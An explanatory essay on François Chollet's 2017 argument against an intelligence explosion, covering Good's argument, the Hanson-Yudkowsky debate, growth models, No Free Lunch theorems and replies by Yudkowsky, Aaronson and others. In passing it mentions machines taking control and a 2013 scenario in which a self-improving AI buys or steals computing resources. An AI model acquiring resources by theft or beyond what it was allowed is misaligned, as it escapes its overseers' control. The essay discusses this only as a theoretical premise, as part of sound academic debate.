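# François Chollet's 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion, the replies to it, and how both have held up

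## The idea of an intelligence explosion before 2017

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines. Those who expect one think a machine slightly better than people at AI research would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. Sceptics mostly accept that machines can help improve machines, but doubt that the improvements would accumulate so fast. Some economists use the term only for growth that would become infinite in a finite time, a much stricter condition than most writers on AI have in mind. In November 2017 the deep learning researcher François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion cannot happen, and several computer scientists and AI theorists replied within weeks. Both sides drew on half a century of earlier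 argument.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the more specific idea of an explosion to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs roughly as follows:

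1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. So an intelligence explosion would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

Good attached a condition to the last line: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's forecast that such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. The forecast failed, but Good's guess that the hardware would be "vast artificial neural circuitry" was more accurate.

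The argument is missing a premise between its third and fourth lines. Each machine might design a better successor, but the gains could shrink so quickly that progress stalled. Good has to assume that each better designer makes a proportionally better successor. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (2010), and thought it the most promising place to attack the argument. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might be followed by gains of 5% and then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

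The thesis does not have to hold forever. Chalmers pointed out that a hundred or so steps would be enough, provided that they added up to something far beyond human ability. The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as there is some capacity which, as it increases, brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Chalmers suggested programming ability. Other abilities that people care about would explode too if they rose along with programming, but whether they do is a separate question for each.

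### Seed AI and the 2008 debate

In the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out how an intelligence explosion might begin. He described a "seed AI", a first AI able to begin improving its own design. He contrasted it with human culture, in which each discovery makes others easier but the brains making the discoveries stay much the same. A seed AI's improvements would also make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky expected the early gains to be small. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can be applied to its own code, but it speeds up once and then has nothing left to improve. He thought an early seed AI would be in nearly the same position, and its programmers would do almost all of the work. Open-ended progress would start only when each round of improvements made enough new ones possible to support the next round.

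*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over this in late 2008. Hanson doubted that one system could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He imagined a firm called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually dominates most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which set out to build tools that improve tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, having never become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders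 and users. If AI is like that, progress will come from many parties trading improvements, and a lone self-improving AI is no more likely to dominate than UberTool.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution and science had produced more and more while the process doing the improving stayed nearly fixed, and that an AI able to rewrite its own design would change that process too. He compared this to an investor who starts reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, so that growth of the form y = f(t) gives way to dy/dt = f(y). He expected such a loop either to die out quickly or to "FOOM", with only a narrow gap in between. As part of his evidence, he argued that the human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet does vastly more than a chimpanzee's, so the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns. Hanson replied that farming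 and industry had each sped up economic growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives most weight to changes in the thinking process itself.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as a ratio. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives it as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power, the effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. A system that works on itself adds to O as it gets smarter. If R stays constant and O rises linearly with I, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for people because of the physical properties of computers.

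### A growth equation

One equation can express most of these positions:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level of ability reached so far, dA/dt is the pace of improvement, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent p is the feedback strength, the percentage by which the pace rises when ability rises by one percent. Economists call this an elasticity. With p = 0, ability has no effect on the pace and growth is linear. With p between 0 and 1, the pace rises less than in proportion to ability, so the percentage growth rate falls. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a definite date, which is what economists strictly mean by an explosion. In Bostrom's ratio, if optimization power grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, then p = a − b.

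Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so A initially grows at 10% a year whatever the value of p. The solution is A = e^(kt) when p = 1, and A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise.

| Feedback strength p | A after 10 years | A after 19 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Unending, with a falling growth rate |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Exponential |
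| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | Infinite at year 20 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last case a shortage of chips, energy or something else must stop the equation from applying before year 20. At year 10, someone with noisy data could easily mistake one curve for its neighbour, but by year 19 the top curve is 60 times higher than the next.

Three of the four cases contain a feedback loop, but only one becomes infinite, so a feedback loop alone does not determine whether there is an explosion. The gap that Yudkowsky thought was narrow also looks wider under this equation, because any p between 0 and 1 gives self-improvement that neither dies out nor runs away. He could have replied that real systems need not follow one smooth curve. He wrote in 2008 that he did not think such equations could really describe a self-improving AI.

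An early version of the argument has p = 2. If AI designers run on the chips they design, and computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit within four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later gave up the essay's argument from hardware trends. The conclusion depends heavily on the exponent, and p = 2 assumes that faster thinking speeds up chip development proportionally, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

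By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the possibility of an intelligence explosion as an open quantitative problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published that year, compared it to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have levelled off. Enrico Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance roughly when the figure would pass 1. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood thinking well enough to do the same for AI. He also set out a case for a "fizzle", in which each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, but he still thought an explosion much more likely.

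Another difficulty is that p depends on how one measures A. For example, exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepted that the argument for an explosion would fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, and asked for a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. Anyone who calls AI progress linear or exponential therefore needs to explain the scale.

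### Objections and replies already in print

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought an intelligence explosion improbable. By an explosion he meant exponential growth that quickly takes AI orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that AI systems usually make easy gains first and then struggle to improve further. A system could improve itself infinitely many times and still not get far. For example, if its intelligence starts at 1, rises by a half, and then rises by half the previous gain each time, it never exceeds 2. Walsh added that even exponential progress in AI might not be enough if the difficulty of the remaining problems grew faster.

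He put more weight on another objection, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but those advances had not improved deep learning itself. According to Walsh, people had made every advance in the algorithms by hard work. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general. Walsh described the AI of the time fairly, but his objection leaves open what happens when a system is good at AI research.

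Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had discussed many of the same limits in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). His reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper bound, though it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. This example refutes the claim that diminishing returns must cap intelligence, but it does little against the claim that they would make progress slow, unless each round of improvement also takes less time than the last. Yampolskiy added that better systems might find better improvements, in which case returns need not diminish at all.

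Yampolskiy called the gap between doing a task and improving at it probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He replied that a machine superior to humans in every domain would also be superior at AI research, which is true by definition but applies only once such a machine exists. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, found Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and pointed to Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, doing more than a millennium of mental work in a day. Such speed would raise k, but whether it would also raise p depends on how much of AI research is thinking.

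Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at UC Berkeley, focused his criticism on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as optimization power does, the two increases cancel out, and Benthall shows that growth then settles to a constant rate, with p falling from 1 to 0. This requires complete cancellation. If recalcitrance rose only as the square root of intelligence, p would be about 0.5, and growth would keep speeding up.

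Benthall argued that recalcitrance is actually high by looking at prediction, which he took to be part of any kind of intelligence. A system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no basis for improving the assumptions it held before seeing any data. Any further improvement has to come from better data or better hardware, and it must get both from outside. Chollet would soon make this dependence on surroundings central to his own case. The argument is strong against a program that becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself without outside resources. It is weaker against the scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, where the AI buys or steals more computers. Benthall allowed that how hard it is to acquire data and hardware depends on the environment and could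 not be settled in general.

Researchers were divided as well. In his essay, Chollet cited a 2015 survey in which 29% of AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely. He most probably meant the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Everitt and colleagues report that its 352 respondents had presented work at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, which would explain the date. The respondents' median estimate for when AI would accomplish every task better than human workers was 2061, and Asian respondents expected this more than 30 years sooner than North Americans did. Because researchers disagreed so much about when AI would reach that level, the 29% is better evidence of what they believed than of how likely an explosion was.

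## What Chollet argued in 2017

François Chollet was a software engineer and AI researcher at Google when he published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on 27 November 2017. Two years earlier he had created Keras, an open-source library that makes it quicker to build and test neural networks. He thought machines might eventually become more intelligent than any one person, but he denied that such a machine would then rapidly design better and better successors.

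### Two earlier pieces

Chollet had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the resources going into science grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, but he thought useful algorithms had become only a few times better.

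He explained this by saying that the first people to enter a field make the big discoveries and leave the harder, smaller ones to their successors. He illustrated this with a simulation of a field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher had a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

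Chollet took this for an exponential decline, which exponentially growing resources would just offset, leaving linear progress. In an exponential decline, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but the second researcher gets 39% of the first one's score and the third gets 79% of the second's. Total impact in the simulation instead rises roughly as the square root of total effort, which would give scores of about 816, 338 and 260. If effort grew exponentially, the simulated field would therefore also progress exponentially, at half the rate, until it began to run out of discoveries. Progress would be linear only if difficulty rose faster than it does in the simulation. Chollet said he had no data behind his assumptions and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

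He also modelled an AI that does AI research and rewrites itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster at finding the next, but each is less valuable than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge and speed therefore approach a ceiling while its discoveries keep losing value, so its progress slows towards zero. The ceiling comes from the assumption that discoveries shrink in value, as it does in Walsh's later example of gains that keep halving. Chollet allowed that progress might be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available, and that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could sustain linear progress, or do better if the resources grew fast enough. An AI could overtake people during the early exponential period, so the model does not rule out what most people mean by an intelligence explosion.

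In July 2017, Chollet's *The future of deep learning* described the AI he expected. Models would become more like computer programs, combining neural networks with explicit steps such as loops and searches. Automatic processes would assemble them from a shared library of parts that had worked on earlier tasks, and engineers would spend their time deciding what the models should aim for. He wrote that one could call such a system an artificial general intelligence. He dismissed a "singularitarian robot apocalypse" as pure fantasy, but put off explaining why. When he gave his reasons in November, he already expected machines to take over much of the work of designing AI.

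### The five claims

Chollet's essay argued against the scenario in which a seed AI slightly better than people at general problem-solving sets off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted Chollet's description as more or less what he had meant by "seed AI". His point-by-point response, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes much of the essay.

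Chollet thought that believers in this scenario misunderstood both intelligence and self-improving systems. His case comes to five claims:

1. There is no general intelligence, only ability at particular kinds of problem.
2. A mind's surroundings, not its brain, now limit what it can do.
3. Most human intelligence is externalized, meaning that people keep it outside their brains in books, tools, institutions and software. Civilization therefore builds AI, and no single mind could.
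4. Self-improving systems meet bottlenecks and counter-reactions, so they improve linearly or along an S-curve.
5. Science, the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, progresses linearly despite exponentially growing effort.

Chollet ended the essay with a similar five-point summary, which the blogger Flo Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. The main difference is that Chollet put science under his fourth point. In his fifth, he forecast that civilization will keep improving its own intelligence in the age of AI, at a roughly linear pace.

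### Why a better brain would not be enough

Chollet supported claim 1 with a theorem and an observation. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. His observation was that every known intelligent system is specialized. The AI systems of 2017 each did one narrow job, such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories. He considered octopuses and humans specialized too, each for the life of its own species.

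To illustrate how specialized the human brain is, Chollet imagined putting a newly made one in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asked whether it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and he argued that they need these to begin controlling a human body. Nobody has done the octopus experiment, so it isn't evidence for his claim.

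Chollet argued that inborn knowledge is not enough either. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild, away from human culture, become in effect animals and cannot pick up language when they return, though he admitted that the evidence was scarce. He concluded that intelligence is situated, meaning that problem-solving ability belongs to a mind together with its body, tools, culture and tasks. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole production line to turn out more goods.

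He put claim 1 more mildly in a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2019, saying that all intelligent systems have "some degree of generality" but specialize in one category of problems. People, for example, have little working memory and find it hard to think even five or ten years ahead. Fridman asked whether ability at one category of tasks could grow exponentially, and Chollet answered that it was "probably possible to some extent". This is a large concession because, in Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, a single ability such as programming is enough if it feeds back into itself. Claim 1 therefore cannot rule out an explosion by itself, since AI research might be one of the tasks at which a specialized system improves very quickly.

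Claim 2 would explain why not. If people's brains were what limited them, Chollet argued, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. As evidence that they do not, he cited research on IQ and success, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes at length. Terman's study of gifted children and a 2006 review by Strenze had found a visible but fairly weak link between the two. According to Chollet, someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but there is no evidence that a person at 170 is more likely than a person at 130 to have a great impact in their field. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124.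 Chollet estimated that roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asked how many of them would solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because very high IQs are rare. The figure of 50,000 fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 points. On the same curve, about 500 million people have an IQ of 124 or more, or 10,000 for every one at 170. Even if people at 170 were a thousand times likelier than the others to make a great discovery, most great discoverers would still have lower IQs. Feynman and Watson show that great science doesn't require an IQ of 170, but their examples are little evidence of how much it would help.

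Chollet also argued that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He thought modern people were somewhat better off, but still limited more by their surroundings than by their brains. In 2019 he attributed Einstein's success to a genius meeting a big problem at the right time. Many people alive today may be just as clever, he said, but still in their "patent clerk days". Likewise, he thought an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

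If surroundings matter this much, most of what people call human intelligence is outside their heads, which is claim 3. A scientist making a breakthrough relies on computers, colleagues, notes, mathematical notation and decades of other people's work. In a passage Crivello quotes, Chollet called the scientist's own work "one last subroutine" in that process and suggested it might matter no more than a single transistor on a chip.

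He applied this to building AI. Billions of people have lived, and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet called this "a purely empirical statement". He expected civilization to design one eventually, through the work of countless people and with far more help from books, computers and mathematics than from raw brainpower. He argued that a superhuman AI, like a person, could not design an intelligence greater than its own on its own. It would contribute to civilization as people do, and civilization would use it to build the next AI.

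Much of the case against a seed AI rests on this extension. Human history is good evidence about what one person can do alone, but it applies to a superhuman AI only if the AI would contribute about as small a share of AI research as one person does now.

### Why self-improvement does not run away

Chollet thought there was no need to speculate about how self-improving systems behave, because they are everywhere. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire can raise larger armies and conquer more land, and an investor with more money can make more money. Each has a feedback loop, but no empire has grown without limit and no investor has ended up owning everything.

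One reason he gave was that when one part of a system improves itself, the parts that do not improve become bottlenecks, which limit the whole process however much the others improve. He also argued that growth can provoke resistance, as when an expanding empire's neighbours unite against it, and that the better the parts become, the harder they are to coordinate. He applied this last point to brains too, suggesting that it might explain why people with very high IQs are, as he believed, more prone to certain mental illnesses. Software was another of his examples. The numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially for decades, but he judged computers to be only incrementally more useful in 2017 than in 1992.

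Chollet's clearest analogy for this is in a clip from the 2019 interview, the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and uses it to accelerate more. The device would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would limit it. Without air, something else would, perhaps the speed of light. In his phrase, "exponential progress triggers exponential friction".

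The essay puts claim 4 in mathematical form by denying that any complex real-world system follows

X(t + 1) = a·X(t), with a > 1.

This rule gives exponential growth, or a feedback strength p of 1 in the earlier growth equation. Chollet expected self-improving systems to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement" instead. Linear improvement means p = 0. A sigmoid, or S-curve, does not have a fixed p. The most common one, the logistic curve, follows

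dA/dt = r·A·(1 − A/K),

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Its feedback strength is 1 − A/(K − A), which starts close to 1, falls to 0 when A reaches half the ceiling, and is negative after that.

A system on an S-curve improves almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling. If the ceiling for machine intelligence is ten thousand times human ability, progress would look like an explosion to anyone living through the first half of the curve. Chollet argues that surroundings put a "hard limit" on intelligence, but his argument does not establish where that limit is. Linear improvement would be much less dramatic, so it matters which of the two patterns his evidence supports.

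His main evidence was science, which he argued progresses linearly. Science produces technology, such as computers and the internet, that speeds up science, so it has the feedback loop that a self-improving AI would have. Even so, Chollet wrote that physics had arguably made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved linearly for decades on essentially all of its measures. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training and work on narrower questions. The physics comparison is a judgement of importance, since progress in physics has no agreed unit.

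Claim 5 raises the question of why growing effort should offset growing difficulty so exactly. In 2012 Chollet assumed that the two cancel out. In the AI Podcast clip he suggested that society expects steady progress and adjusts its investment to match. If people invest less in research and progress slows, easier discoveries are left for someone else to pick up. But this explanation makes science a poorer guide to self-improving AI. If research moves at a steady pace because society pays for that pace, a society that wanted faster progress could buy at least some. The straight line would then reflect how much people chose to spend rather than how fast research can go.

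### How the claims depend on one another

Claims 1 to 3 are about what intelligence is, and claims 4 and 5 are about how fast it can grow. Claim 2 does not depend on claim 1, because even a completely general mind could be short of tools, data or worthwhile problems. Claim 3 connects the two groups, because if only civilization can build better AI, then science, which is how civilization solves hard problems, is the right precedent for what AI will do. The slow progress of human science would be a much worse guide if one machine could build better AI alone. Claim 5 provides most of the evidence for claim 4.

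The claims also differ in kind, and so in what could refute them.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No general intelligence | Mostly conceptual, with some observation | One system that learns many unrelated tasks as well as people do, with little built in for each |
| 2. Surroundings are the limit | Empirical, about the present | Much greater achievements from a better mind given the same tools, data and problems |
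| 3. Civilization builds AI | Empirical about the past, predictive about AI | An AI that designs a better successor with little help from people or other systems |
| 4. Self-improvement is linear or S-shaped | An empirical generalization, used as a prediction | A complex self-improving system that grows exponentially for a long time |
| 5. Science is linear | Empirical | A good measure of scientific output that rises faster than linearly |

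Claim 1 matters to the debate only if it means that any mind is too specialized to be far better than people at most of what people do. No observation could refute the weaker reading, that every mind is better at some conceivable problems than at others. Claim 2 contains the word "now", so it could have been true in 2017 and become false since.

Claim 4, as Chollet worded it, is stronger than his argument requires. A system could grow exponentially at 3% a year and never produce anything people would call an explosion. Evidence of exponential growth would therefore refute the claim without showing that an explosion is likely. To show that an explosion is likely, the evidence would have to show very fast growth or self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

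### Impossible or implausible

Chollet's website now lists the essay as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". The original title said "Impossibility", and early readers objected to that word. Aaronson and Boaz Barak, who both did, are theoretical computer scientists, and in their field an impossibility result is a theorem. In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of "the impossibility advertised in the title". Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay, though "in particular not with the title".

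The two titles match two conclusions that run through the essay. The strong one is that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", and flatly denied that superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves. The weak one is that AI will keep improving with AI's help, but slowly and through the efforts of a whole society. His five claims could at best establish the weak conclusion, because they generalize from empires, investors, scientists and people with high IQs, and no number of such cases rules out a system that behaves differently. By 2019 he was defending something close to the weak conclusion. He told Fridman that one can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", and that his case was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" but a challenge to a dominant story.

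Even the weak conclusion combines two ideas, that progress will be slow and that it will be spread across society. The blogger aqsalose, in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, pointed out that the argument from civilization rules out only a single superintelligent agent appearing out of nowhere. Claims 1 to 3 could all be true while thousands of AI systems, companies and laboratories rapidly improved one another. Only claims 4 and 5 give a reason to expect AI to improve slowly.

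Chollet made a forecast about speed. He wrote that civilization had long been improving its own problem-solving, and that "better brains" would "not qualitatively affect" the process any more than earlier intelligence-enhancing technologies had. If he was right, AI progress should stay roughly linear even after AI systems do a large share of the research.

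## The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

Chollet's critics first attacked claim 1, that there is no general intelligence, and the theorem he used to support it. Claim 2, that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do, led to a separate argument about how much can be learned about machines from the limits of human geniuses. Both arguments soon involved the board game Go, because a program had just taught itself to play it at a superhuman level in three days.

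### The No Free Lunch theorem

The best-known version of the theorem is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of points, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A problem is one way of giving values to all the points, so 100 points with 10 possible values each make 10^100 problems. A search algorithm visits one new point at a time, and chooses it using only what it has found so far. The theorem is that for any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂,

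Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂).

Both sums run over every possible problem f, m is the number of points visited, and d is any particular sequence of values found. So all algorithms do equally well on average over all problems, by any measure of success that depends only on the values found. In a search for the highest point, an algorithm that climbs uphill does no better on average than one that heads downhill or one that picks points at random.

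A similar theorem holds for prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. With 1 for tasty and 0 for not, there are eight possible three-day histories, from 000 to 111, assumed here to be equally likely. A predictor sees the first two bits and guesses the third. Each of the four possible openings fits exactly two strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so the guess is right for one string and wrong for the other. Every predictor is therefore right on exactly four of the eight strings.

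Even when the rules guess all three bits, they all do equally well across the eight strings. For any rule, each pattern of right and wrong guesses matches exactly one string. Each of the 128 possible rules therefore gets all three bits right on one string, two right on three strings, one right on three strings and none right on the last.

Now suppose that the first bit is random but each later bit has a 90% chance of repeating the one before it. The strings 000 and 111 each have a probability of 40.5%, while 010 and 101 each have a probability of only 0.5%. A predictor that always repeats the previous bit gets the third bit right 90% of the time, and one that always guesses the opposite gets it right 10% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the strings are not equally likely.

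### Why the theorem does not rule out general intelligence

Treating every history as equally likely means assuming that nobody can learn from experience. However many tasty breakfasts have come before, the next one is as likely to be bad as good. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the search theorem holds for a set of problems in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Any reshuffling of a problem's values among its points must produce another problem in the set, and all the problems must be equally likely. Maps of real mountains don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights at random would produce a field of spikes instead of another mountain. Wolpert and Macready had themselves written in 1997 that the problems people face in practice certainly do not come from such an even mix.

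Aaronson objected that the theorem is trivial, since it amounts to the fact that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. He thought that citing it to claim anything useful about AI's limits was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky's version of the objection was that people can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to remain a good guide. People would fail in a universe whose future had no connection with its past, but no AI will have to work in such a universe.

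Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends the theorem against this kind of dismissal by arguing that we can know the world has some structure without knowing which algorithm suits it. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tries several methods and picks the one that best predicts data held back from training. Deliberately picking the worst method does just as well when results are averaged over all possible problems. Preferring the best one therefore relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to average over all possible problems. They keep a weaker result, that any method which learns from data alone will fail in some situation where another method succeeds.

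So every learner needs some built-in expectations. Chollet's argument needed more than this, because the expectations can be very broad, such as that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that an ordinary general-purpose algorithm may already suit the whole range of problems that people care about, so it is a mistake to take the theorem to mean, as people often do, that an algorithm must suit a particular field to do well in it.

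Later experiments support this. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how simple data are by the length of the shortest program that produces them. At most about one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, but real datasets shrink far more than that. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, as images and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned to predict well even though the images looked nothing like photographs.

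Aaronson and Yudkowsky were right about the no free lunch theorem, and their point did not depend on the later experiments. The theorem is about all possible problems, but Chollet used it to draw a conclusion about the problems of one orderly universe.

### Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky agreed that no mind is perfectly general but argued that some are much more general than others. He compared four ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips. The first, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but useless for learning about any other coin.

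Next comes Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the rule by assuming that the coin's true chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The probability of a particular sequence with M heads and N tails is then

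∫₀¹ θ^M (1 − θ)^N dθ = M! N!/(M + N + 1)!.

Adding one more head to the sequence changes this to (M + 1)! N!/(M + N + 2)!, and dividing the second expression by the first gives the rule. The rule gives a chance of heads of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails.

Laplace's rule must estimate from the flips what the first rule already assumes, but this adds surprisingly little loss. The table gives the loss of three predictors over 1,000 flips, compared with a predictor that uses the coin's true odds. The figures are for sequences in which heads come up exactly as often as expected. A loss of one bit means that a predictor gave the observed sequence half as much probability as the predictor using the true odds did.

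| Coin's true chance of heads | Loss of "always 0.73" | Loss of "always 0.5" | Loss of Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 bits | 159 bits | 5 bits |
| 50% | 172 bits | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| 7% | 1,423 bits | 634 bits | 6 bits |

Yudkowsky wrote that Laplace's rule may not be a free lunch, but "it's not all that expensive". A fixed rule beats Laplace's by about 5 bits on the one coin it suits, but loses by more than 150 bits on the others.

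People are more general than Laplace's rule, which only counts heads and tails. Someone who sees HTTHTTHTT soon expects the pattern to continue, and becomes more confident with each repetition. After 100 repetitions of HTT, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 33% chance of being heads, although heads comes next in the pattern.

The most general predictor on the ladder is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It starts with every program that could generate the sequence, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. As the flips come in, it discards the programs that got them wrong and predicts by the combined weight of those that remain. If the flips keep repeating HTT, the program that repeats HTT forever soon dominates because it is very short. Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program can produce, given enough data.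 No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce a next flip. Rathmanner and Hutter take it as proof that general learning is possible in principle, assuming only that the world has some structure.

The ladder shows that generality comes in degrees, and that gaining more of it need not mean giving up much. This answers the strong reading of claim 1 well, that every mind is too specialized to far outperform people at most of what people do. It does not show that anyone can build a machine far above people on the ladder, since the only example Yudkowsky placed there cannot be run.

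It also leaves open how much experience hard problems need. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet that any general learner needs some experience, but pointed out that "some" does not mean "a large amount". The amount could still be large, because patterns shorten the search for an answer only where they exist. If a lock has a random six-digit code, even the most general intelligence possible must expect to try about half a million combinations.

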